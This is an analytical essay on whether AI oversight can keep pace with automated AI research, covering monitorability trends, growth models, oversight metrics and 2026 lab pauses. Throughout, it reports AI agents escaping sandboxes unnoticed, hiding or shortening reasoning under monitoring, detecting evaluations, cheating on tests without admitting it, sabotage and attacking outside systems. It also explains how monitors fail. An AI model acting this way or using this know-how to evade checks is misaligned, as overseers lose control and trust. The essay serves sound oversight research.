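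A more encouraging result comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Their method lets several weaker overseers restrain a stronger agent without having to understand its whole plan. The agent suggests actions and scores how useful each would be. Each overseer scores the same actions, along with a cautious default such as doing nothing. The further an action's scores are from the default's, the larger its penalty:

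**adjusted score = agent's score − caution × sum of the overseers' differences from the default**

Suppose the agent gives an action 10 points and the default 2, and the overseers' differences add up to 6. With a caution level of 1, the action scores 4 and goes ahead. With a level of 1.5, it scores 1 and the agent has to take the default.

The system adjusts the caution level after each action. If the target is one violation in 20 actions, each violation raises caution 19 times as much as each safe action lowers it, so the level is steady only when violations are about 5% of actions. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate will meet the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that enough caution eventually prevents harm.

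In a test on software tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was deliberately working against them. The method also reduced ethical violations in text-based games. In both settings, the violation rate was close to the target.

The method needs feedback after each action on whether a violation occurred. If nobody detects an act of sabotage, the system counts it as safe and becomes slightly less cautious. The guarantee also limits only the average rate of violations, so it offers little protection where one violation could be disastrous. The method is best suited to frequent, recoverable mistakes that a later test will expose.

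### Properties that make agents easier to monitor

Even a very capable monitor can catch only what shows up in the evidence it sees. Monitorability is the likelihood that a monitor can catch an agent that does something undesirable. It depends on the agent as well as the monitor, so it can fall even as monitors improve.

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities for *Loss of Oversight*, a report AISI published in May 2026. They concluded that current oversight depends on properties of today's models that are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. They identified more than 20 ways this could happen.

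AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, groups the available evidence into a model's internal activity, its written reasoning, its actions and its messages to other agents. Written reasoning is currently the most informative. Actions are enough when they are obviously harmful, but the same action can be innocent or harmful depending on its purpose. Agents mostly store memories and exchange messages as text. If future systems used lists of numbers instead, or kept changing their own parameters during use, monitors would have much less to read.

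The experts disagreed about some of the most important possibilities, including latent reasoning, in which a model works through a problem internally instead of writing out the steps. If it replaced written reasoning, laboratories would lose one of their best sources of evidence. Experts also disagreed about whether watching and blocking actions would be enough to prevent harm. If not, the loss of readable reasoning matters more, and laboratories need stronger evidence that a model is trustworthy before they use it.

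Taylor (2026), giving his personal view in a post about the report, calls current oversight "pretty decent" but thinks conditions today may be unusually favourable. The report's ratings of likelihood and severity also cover only the period before AI research is fully automated, after which oversight could become harder.

### The trends that AISI measured

AISI followed up on 2 December 2026 with *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reports that many of these properties were weakening in models tested before release, some faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main measurements.

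**Solving problems without written steps.** GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The previous best model could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics may not be typical of research. But if an agent can do the equivalent of 40 minutes of human thinking without writing it down, a monitor could miss a whole stage of its planning.

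**Controlling what the reasoning contains.** AISI asked models to leave particular information out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to do this, the results don't show how often it happens in normal use.

**Getting past a monitor that reads only actions.** AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox. In the least protected version, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model, which AISI calls DERWENT.

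Those percentages exclude refusals. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The result is evidence that the model can escape unnoticed, but it is a poor guide to how often the model would do so in real work.

A monitor's detection rate in a test may not apply to ordinary work, where agents are less likely to believe they are being evaluated. In 96% of runs in one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning. In an OpenAI study of six models, reported by Exame, the models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real coding sessions.

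Agents may also misbehave without writing about it. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models often did not reason about it in writing, and they did not reliably admit it when asked.

### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor. It gave the model more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about what its reasoning should contain. In an earlier version of this test, a typical instruction was to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

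OpenAI prefers a low score for control over reasoning, because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily use it to mislead a monitor. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the model sometimes wrote much less. Some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning. Astra became even harder to monitor when researchers told it to avoid detection.

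The change was quick. When OpenAI first published this measure, GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled only 0.3% of its reasoning texts at 10,000 characters, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. A study of 13 models had also found that some kinds of reinforcement learning greatly reduced this control, which suggested that further training might keep the problem small. Control is harder over longer texts, and these were probably more than twice as long as the texts in the Astra comparison. But length can't explain the rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra, since OpenAI compared them at the same length.

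A model's ability to control its reasoning is only indirect evidence of danger. In some OpenAI tests, models with more control were no better at avoiding monitors, according to Инк, a Russian business magazine. Astra also produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may have behaved better, or its reasoning may have given the monitor less to find. To distinguish between these explanations, a laboratory could plant known violations in both models' transcripts and check whether its monitor catches them equally often.

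### What better monitors and design choices can preserve

Some results improve with better monitors. In all four games, overseers became more skilled as their general ability rose. Better monitors may also partly explain why detection of reward hacking improved on METR's labelled transcripts. In AISI's sandbox tests, the monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

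Access to reasoning can also help a great deal, despite the poor result with GPT-6.2 Astra. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that monitors that read agents' reasoning did better in practical settings than those that read only actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. When AISI tested models for sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview produced outputs that were misleading when compared with its reasoning more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did. A monitor that read only the outputs would have missed the difference.

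A model's reasoning can be useful to a monitor without fully explaining how the model reached its answer, because the monitor needs only enough evidence to recognise a harmful action. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one, which makes its reasoning a poor explanation. A laboratory can test whether the reasoning still provides enough evidence by running the same monitor with and without it, as AISI did, and keeping whichever version misses fewer harmful actions.

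Companies can choose to preserve some of this evidence. Инк reports OpenAI's finding that reasoning has become less transparent partly because of decisions about architecture, training and cost. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger model that writes little, and the smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power. If agents use 20% of a laboratory's research computing and longer reasoning increases their use by half, the laboratory's total rises by 10%. That is more than the 6.8% that the laboratory in the earlier example spent on all its checking, so a company under pressure to cut costs may prefer the less readable model.

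Developers can also keep agents' memories and messages in text, and measure these properties in every new model. AISI points out that companies don't routinely track many of them, so some oversight could disappear without anyone noticing.

If readable reasoning disappears, a laboratory will need other evidence. It could use simple probes of a model's internal activity, which already work well enough for some products, or train models to report their own misconduct. Neither method is ready to replace written reasoning. More advanced ways of reading internal activity are still experimental, and experts disagree about whether a model that learns to be honest in training would stay honest in real use.

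## Comparing how fast oversight and capability improve

More capable models are better monitors, but they are also harder to monitor when they act as agents. A laboratory whose oversight works today therefore has to ask whether each advance helps the monitor or the agent more, and whether faster research changes the answer.

### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes the problem using a toy model of a single developer with two moving limits. The capability frontier is the most powerful system the developer has built, and the safety range covers the levels of capability the developer knows how to make safe. The frontier has to stay within the range at every stage.

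In the capability feedback loop, better AI systems automate more of the work of building still better ones. In the safety feedback loop, they help with alignment research, risk assessment and governance. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or hold it back.

If a laboratory automates capability research but leaves safety research to people, the capability frontier will advance faster without the safety range expanding any faster. Automating both may still fail, because a good automated safety researcher could arrive too late to help or the laboratory could give it too little computing power.

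### When speed cancels out

A small model shows when the pace of research matters. It is illustrative, and nobody has fitted it to a laboratory's data.

Let *C* be the ability of AI systems to do AI research. Lermen considers what happens if they improve in proportion to the ability they already have:

**d*C*/d*t* = *k* × *C***

The left-hand side is how fast *C* grows, and *k* is a constant. If *k* is 1.39 a year, *C* doubles every six months. Lermen notes that this assumes automated research can overcome slow experiments, limited data, scarce hardware and diminishing returns to ideas.

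Let *O* be the ability to oversee those systems. AI does oversight research too, so the growth of *O* also depends on *C*:

**d*O*/d*t* = *m* × *s* × *C***

Here *s* is the share of AI research effort that goes to oversight, and *m* is the yield, or how much oversight ability each unit of effort produces. Since both equations contain *C*, *O* gains *m* × *s*/*k* for every unit that *C* gains. The ratio *O*/*C* therefore settles at *m* × *s*/*k*, whatever its starting value.

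Suppose the ratio starts at 1 and *m* × *s*/*k* is 0.5. The gap between the ratio and 0.5 halves each time *C* doubles, so the ratio is 0.75 after one doubling, 0.63 after two and 0.56 after three. If automation doubles both *k* and *m*, the ratio passes through the same values and settles at 0.5, but in half the time.

In this case, speed cancels out of the ratio. This happens only if automation raises the yield of oversight research as much as it raises the growth of capability, and the laboratory keeps giving oversight the same share of effort. Even then, the model doesn't show whether a ratio of 0.5 is enough, because its units are arbitrary and only changes in the ratio are meaningful. A laboratory that started with poor oversight would still have it.

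If automation triples *k* but only doubles *m*, the ratio *m*/*k* falls to two-thirds of its former value. A laboratory that gave 10% of its research effort to oversight would have to give 15% to keep the ratio unchanged. If *k* is proportional to the effort left for capability research, about 14% would be enough, because moving effort to oversight would also slow capability progress.

### Diminishing returns

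The model assumes that twice as much research ability always improves oversight twice as fast. Oversight research may instead get harder as it advances, or depend on things that more AI researchers can't supply. One way to represent this is to raise *C* to a power *r* below 1:

**d*O*/d*t* = *m* × *s* × *C*^*r***

In the long run, *O* then grows in proportion to *C*^*r*, and the ratio *O*/*C* falls towards zero. The table gives the long-run ratio as a percentage of its starting value.

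| Growth in *C* | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 100% | 63% | 32% |
| 100 times | 100% | 40% | 10% |
| 1,000 times | 100% | 25% | 3% |

A laboratory can hold the ratio steady for a while by increasing *s*. With *r* at 0.8, a share that starts at 10% has to rise to 16% once *C* has grown tenfold and 25% once it has grown a hundredfold. With *r* at 0.5, oversight would need all of the research effort once *C* had grown a hundredfold.

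In this version, the size of the gap depends on pace as well as on *r*. Suppose capability doubles every four months and oversight every six, so *r* is two-thirds. After two years, capability has grown 64-fold and oversight 16-fold, leaving a fourfold gap. If both improve twice as fast, the gap after two years is 16-fold. Doubling times of about four months are plausible for some inputs to research. Lermen finds that computing power and algorithmic efficiency together double every 3.7 months.

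Capability research may also have diminishing returns. If returns diminish at the same rate in capability and oversight research, each unit of *C* again brings *m* × *s*/*k* units of *O*, and speed cancels out as before. Oversight falls steadily behind only if its returns diminish faster than those of capability research. A laboratory that wants to rely on the comparison therefore needs evidence about both kinds of research, not just evidence that oversight is getting harder.

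### When falling behind costs overseers their tools

In both versions of the model, AI systems keep helping with oversight no matter how far it falls behind. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has built a more detailed model in which they may stop helping. People need AI assistance to keep up with advanced systems, but that assistance is useful only while people can still catch and correct AI systems that don't cooperate, so overseers who fall too far behind can lose the help they need to catch up.

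A change to the simple model shows the danger. Suppose *O*/*C* has settled at 0.5, and that below 0.3 the overseers' AI assistants become so unreliable that the yield *m* drops by three-quarters. If *k* temporarily doubles, the ratio falls towards 0.25, dropping below 0.3 once *C* has grown fivefold. Even if *k* then returns to normal, the ratio keeps falling towards 0.125. To get back above 0.3, the laboratory would have to give oversight more than 2.4 times its earlier share of effort. If the fast period had ended before the ratio reached 0.3, the ratio would have recovered to 0.5 with no extra effort.

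EleutherAI's own model has no such sharp threshold. It divides the AI work that goes into building future AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Work is uncooperative if a mature audit would flag it in retrospect as misbehaviour and it tends to lead to more such work in later systems. Cooperative work likewise leads to more cooperative work, but it also produces some uncooperative work by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Monitors, audits and repairs to training data counteract the growth of uncooperative work.

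With EleutherAI's central assumptions, uncooperative work settles at about 25% of the total. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it calls that line somewhat arbitrary. Any one of these changes would bring the share just below the line:

- leakage at half the estimated rate
- uncooperative systems that spread about 30% less effectively than cooperative ones
- detection and repair that work three to six times better than assumed

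All three are within EleutherAI's range of uncertainty, so the model doesn't justify either confidence or despair. Its results on timing are more informative. They are measured from parity, the point at which AI contributes as much to AI development as people do. In the median failing case, uncooperative work passes 20% when AI contributes ten times as much as people, which is about 1.4 years after parity if growth is exponential. In the fastest failures, this happens about five months after parity. No single handover of control decides the outcome, so a laboratory that waits for an obvious turning point may never see one.

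Observed misbehaviour usually rises with actual misbehaviour, but for every good path there is a bad one on which the observed misbehaviour looks almost the same. EleutherAI suggests rerunning newer audits on older models to see how much the earlier audits missed. If last year's audit found 20 bad cases in a set of transcripts and this year's finds 30 in the same set, last year's caught at most two-thirds of the bad cases. EleutherAI finds evidence in the documents Anthropic publishes with its models that newer audits uncover more misbehaviour in the same model.

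EleutherAI's central estimate assumes that all AI misbehaviour reproduces itself in later systems, which EleutherAI says is not true today. If only a fraction does, uncooperative work stays rare. The model also keeps leakage constant, although a laboratory might make more mistakes if it hurries and fewer if it is careful.

### Whether automation helps capability research more

Lermen argues that automation will raise *k* more than *m*. Capability research has benchmarks in code, mathematics and reasoning, with known answers that an automated researcher can use to improve its work. Alignment research mostly lacks such benchmarks, because properties such as not deceiving people are hard to define and score. Alignment research also has to answer conceptual questions, such as what a system should do when the people instructing it disagree.

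Models that recognise tests make the problem worse. In tests of Claude Mythos that Lermen cites, probes of the model's internal activity found signs that it recognised the evaluation in 29% of transcripts, though it mentioned this in only about 1%. Lermen adds that automated oversight needs a trustworthy AI overseer, and that producing one is a goal of alignment research. Slow progress in alignment research would therefore also delay the automated oversight that is supposed to compensate for it.

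Lermen's claim that models can't fake high performance on capability tasks is too strong. METR's labelled transcripts show that agents cheat on coding benchmarks too, and the scores are unreliable unless someone catches the cheating. Carlsmith similarly argues that agents which exploit their tests or flatter researchers into bad ideas would also slow capability research. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to solve part of the evaluation problem. But the stakes are higher for alignment, because a failed method could leave a laboratory with a system that works against it, while a failed capability experiment wastes a training run.

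Carlsmith also points out that alignment research has some advantages over other sciences. Researchers can repeat experiments quickly, and they can read or change anything inside the model they are studying, whereas neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain. Capability research involves more than raising a score, particularly when experiments are expensive or tasks take a long time.

The size of the difference then depends on how much of each kind of research has a usable score. Suppose automation makes scored research five times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If 80% of capability research has a score but only 40% of oversight research does, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 2.8 for capability research and 1.5 for oversight research. The ratio *O*/*C* would settle at about 53% of its former value. The 80% and 40% are invented, but a laboratory could estimate its own percentages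 from a list of its projects.

### Evidence on automated alignment research

In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, agents far outperformed two human researchers. This is the clearest sign that automation can make oversight research more productive. But a score measured performance on the task, so the result supports a large rise in *m* only for the parts of oversight research that resemble capability research.

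In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that Anthropic's automated alignment researchers mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. The study also compared them with 28 human researchers. Mitigating these failures is closer to the daily work of making a model safe than a single benchmark is, and success on all ten makes it hard to dismiss automated alignment research as unworkable.

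Even if the targets were a random sample of similar problems, the true success rate after ten successes could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The targets are unlikely to represent failures that nobody has noticed, since researchers can target only failures that somebody has identified. Mitigating a known failure helps oversight by reducing how often monitors have to catch it, but it does not make the monitors better at finding new failures.

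Neither experiment measures how quickly *m* is changing. That would require repeating the same kind of test with successive generations of agents, on new problems of similar difficulty. A comparison with people at one date can show that agents are useful, but *k* might still be rising faster than *m*.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The evidence on *k* is better. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

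METR estimates that AI capability on well-specified tasks is improving twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR at length. The main public evidence for the speedup is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. This index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

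METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic is working at twice its earlier pace and would be working at 1.2 times that pace without AI.

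AI gave most of this help by assisting people and did little research fully autonomously. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the informal polls behind this figure as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

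If each doubling of *C* adds the same number of points to the index, doubling the index's growth rate means doubling *k*. The next table applies METR's range to the simple model without diminishing returns and gives the long-run *O*/*C* as a percentage of its value at the old pace.

| Increase in *k* | *m* × *s* unchanged | *m* × *s* up by half | *m* × *s* doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 77% | 115% | 154% |
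| 2 times | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 times | 33% | 50% | 67% |

Nobody has published the figures needed to choose a column. Anthropic has reported the share of its compute that goes to safety work for only one week, so outsiders can't tell whether *s* has risen, and METR's study of pace did not produce a matching estimate for oversight. Weak evidence suggests that oversight is lagging, since detection of sandbagging on METR's labelled transcripts barely improved in roughly a year, while Anthropic's pace doubled. But that evidence comes from one task with staged examples, and detection of reward hacking improved more.

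The doubling could be an overestimate. Infobae notes that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR was also unsure how far the acceleration extended to broader, less clearly specified tasks, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's text. Lermen's argument predicts rapid progress on verifiable tasks. But that progress would also occur if automation helped oversight research as much as capability research, so METR's result can't confirm his claim about the difference.

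METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Over that period, at least, this favours Lermen's assumption that capability grows at a rate proportional to its current level. METR has little confidence in the finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

METR says the evidence Anthropic redacted often had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. ETV Bharat reports that McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

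Even a company's own figure for *k* can be out of date. METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times the old pace, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer internal models.

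### What does not speed up

Some of the evidence that oversight needs, such as incidents in real use, arrives at its own pace, however capable the AI systems are.

The next table shows how much capability would grow during processes of fixed length. The doubling times and the board that meets quarterly are illustrative.

| Process | Time taken | Growth if *C* doubles every 4 months | Growth if *C* doubles every 2 months |
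|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering that a Claude model had sent a false police report | 72 days | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| METR's study of Anthropic | 11 weeks | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| Waiting for the next board meeting | Up to 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| Observing a model through a year of use | 12 months | 8 times | 64 times |

More AI assistance could shorten some of this time. Better monitors might have found the police report within minutes. But some failures occur only when somebody uses a system in unusual circumstances, and developing the next model faster doesn't make users encounter those circumstances more often.

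Outside replication has a similar problem. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, at least one of them while METR was still working there. At twice the earlier pace, the 11-week study spanned about 22 weeks of progress at the old rate. AI can help outsiders analyse data faster, but they also have to negotiate access, interview staff and agree on what they may publish. To repeat an experiment, an outside laboratory needs enough computing power and, often, access to an unreleased model.

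Decisions by boards, governments and groups of companies take time mostly because people have to consult one another, settle conflicts of interest and take responsibility for the result. Faster analysis of the evidence does little to shorten this work. An AI system can draft the options in an hour, but a government that needs three months to agree on a rule will still need most of those three months.

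## Deciding when research should wait for oversight

A laboratory whose oversight is falling behind can improve its checks, restrict its agents or slow the research. To choose well, it needs to know which check is failing. It should also decide how to respond before a deadline or a rival's new model makes waiting harder.

### Metrics from everyday work

Chan and colleagues think automated oversight could reduce some risks of automated research, but that nobody yet knows whether it will be enough. They propose 14 metrics to help companies and governments find out. Some come from experiments, such as planting sabotage to test a monitor. The six in the table come from a laboratory's ordinary records and staff.

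| Metric | What it shows | What it costs to collect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far AI influences choices such as launching a training run, and how people check its advice | A short survey at each sign-off, once the company has agreed which decisions count | Staff may understate AI's role, and the answers don't show whether the decision was good |
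| Researchers' time | How many hours people spend reviewing AI work | Tracking software, and a way to protect employees' privacy | People can spend an hour on a review without paying much attention |
| Retrospectives on missed defects | How many faults get past each kind of review, and how long they stay hidden | The most effort of the six, because staff have to label AI-written work and re-examine a sample | It leaves out faults that nobody ever finds |
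| Subversion incidents | How often agents sabotage real research or hide misbehaviour | Engineers and computing power for monitoring | The count falls if agents get better at hiding |
| Distribution of compute | How much goes to agents, experiments and, if recorded separately, monitoring | Fairly little, since companies already track compute for planning | Companies sort their work differently, and more efficient monitors can look like less monitoring |
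| Permission lists | Which actions agents may take without a person's approval | Fairly little, though every team has to keep its entries current | It omits informal exceptions and careless approvals |

The retrospectives come closest to measuring the oversight gap. Chan and colleagues suggest re-examining random samples of code changes, data analyses and logs of how training runs were monitored, and recording how each item was originally reviewed. But comparing reviewed with unreviewed work can be misleading. If 2% of each group turns out to have serious faults, review looks useless, even though reviewers may have received the riskiest work and removed most of its faults. A laboratory can avoid this problem by choosing at random which work gets extra review.

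Counts of subversion incidents are hard to interpret without a detection rate. Suppose a laboratory finds 12 incidents in spring and nine in autumn. If its monitors caught 80% of planted attempts in spring but only 45% in autumn, subversion probably rose, from about 15 incidents to about 20, even though the reported count fell.

Companies have published parts of these metrics, mostly as single figures. Anthropic has given the share of compute it used for safety work in one week, the share of work sessions its staff spend managing agents, and one retrospective on bugs in its public chat service. OpenAI has described several incidents and some of its agents' permissions. Neither company appears to have published a survey of AI's role in high-stakes decisions, a complete permission list, or a regular count of incidents with the detection rate needed to interpret it.

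Some of this reluctance is understandable, because figures on decisions and compute can reveal a company's strategy. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect these figures confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals.

### Setting the threshold early

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a way to decide in advance when to delay AI work. A developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability, and to delaying development or release if the safeguards aren't ready. People who disagree about whether a danger is near can still agree on what to do if it arrives.

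The companies' thresholds for automated research mostly concern what AI can do. Anthropic's, for example, refers to AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. But oversight can fail without any new capability, for instance if a software update disconnects a monitor. A laboratory therefore also needs commitments based on how well its oversight performs. It might decide that agents may no longer merge code without a second check if reviewers catch fewer than 70% of planted errors.

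Most of the metrics describe what has already happened, so the threshold needs a margin. Suppose a detection rate is falling by five percentage points a quarter, and the laboratory takes one quarter to produce the figure and another to act on it. If it can't accept a rate below 70%, it has to act when the report shows 80%. The margin has to be larger if faster research makes the rate fall more quickly.

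### Responses and their costs

**More compute for checking** helps when the monitors work well but don't read everything. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors. If agents use a fifth of research computing, as in the earlier example, this monitoring takes 4% of the total, compared with 2.8% for the two monitoring layers in that example. The laboratory has to buy more chips or do less research to make room for the extra monitoring, and it gains little if the added monitors miss the same problems as the existing ones.

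Narrower permissions help when checks happen too late to prevent harm. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Without it, agents can't look up a current web page or test software against a live service, and engineers have to rebuild the systems around the agents. OpenAI says tighter security in its research environments has brought great cost and delays to frontier research.

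**A cap on unreviewed work** suits a laboratory whose agents produce more than it can check. Some agents will then sit idle or do less useful tasks while they wait for review.

Pausing a class of training is most useful when the laboratory doesn't know how far a problem extends. A pause stops sound experiments along with dangerous ones, but it gives engineers time to investigate without new activity adding to the problem. It won't fix a permanent shortage of reviewers, because the same volume of work returns when the pause ends.

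### Letting checking set the speed

Suppose a laboratory lets at most 1,600 agent-written changes wait for review, and can check 800 a week to its required standard. Once the queue is full, agents can submit a new change only when a person or monitor finishes checking an old one. If the laboratory checks changes in order, none waits more than about two weeks. Over time, agents can't get more than 800 changes a week reviewed, whether they can write 2,000 or 20,000.

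This rule keeps oversight in pace with research, because research can't speed up until checking does. If better monitors double checking to 1,600 changes a week, research can double too. This gives research managers a reason to invest in better checks.

It also gives them a reason to accept hurried reviews, which let more work through. The cap therefore has to depend on review quality as well as numbers. For example, the laboratory could lower the cap whenever reviewers and monitors catch too few planted faults.

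Competition makes such a rule hard to keep. Suppose two laboratories start level and their capability doubles every four months. If one stops completely for 11 days, its rival will be about 6% ahead when it restarts, and if it stops for six weeks, the lead will be 27%. A permanent cap that slows growth by a quarter would leave it further behind after a year, when its capability would have grown 4.8-fold and its rival's eightfold.

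If capability doubled every two months, the six-week stop would leave the rival 61% ahead. A stop of the same length therefore gives a rival a larger lead as research speeds up, although faster research is also more likely to require a stop.

OpenAI makes a similar complaint about acting alone. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the company says it paused at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It wants common standards so that more careful developers don't fall behind.

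When one company holds back a model, its rivals could also hold back theirs. After OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, thezvi proposed in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic hold back its next large models until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic would lose little by waiting while it was ahead. But holding back a release doesn't slow automated research if the company still uses the model internally.

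### What laboratories paused in 2026

OpenAI paused access to a model trained for long tasks after seeing failures during internal use that its earlier evaluations had missed. It did this before it knew that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company used those failures to build new evaluations and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

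The Hugging Face incident led to a broader pause. OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer to gather evidence from smaller runs, and restarted it on 28 August. Experts told Fortune that the compute used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

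OpenAI also no longer lets an agent continue indefinitely while staff are unsure about an alert. If the monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of the monitors finding a problem, so an agent taking 400 actions an hour could still take 400 more between the finding and the pause.

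Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations, as it reported in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI's August work didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

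Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down agents. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out a difficult route, which more capable agents might find.

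The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

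These episodes show that a leading company can stop important work and restart it within weeks, but they are weaker evidence that companies will stop in time. In OpenAI's accounts, the pauses followed incidents, unexpected failures and early signs that Astra might cross the company's threshold for cyberattack capability. None began because a routine oversight metric had crossed a limit.

### Safety cases before training continues

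On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI was already putting its safety guidelines for AI training into practice. Under the guidelines, the documentation for a training run covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time,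 training stops automatically. If a new flaw undermines the safety case, staff have to begin a plan for pausing all the affected runs.

If training can't continue without an argument that it is safe enough, the training team has to make that case, and someone who wants to stop a run no longer has to show that it is dangerous. The automatic stop is also better than an alert that requires a person to act, provided that staff can't acknowledge an alert without investigating it.

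The reviewers with a veto still work for the company, and the evidence they judge is harder to obtain before training than after it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deployment. A developer can test a finished system, but training changes the model, so early test results may not hold for the model at the end of the run. A safety case for training therefore has to rely more on containment and monitoring, and someone has to update it as the run proceeds.

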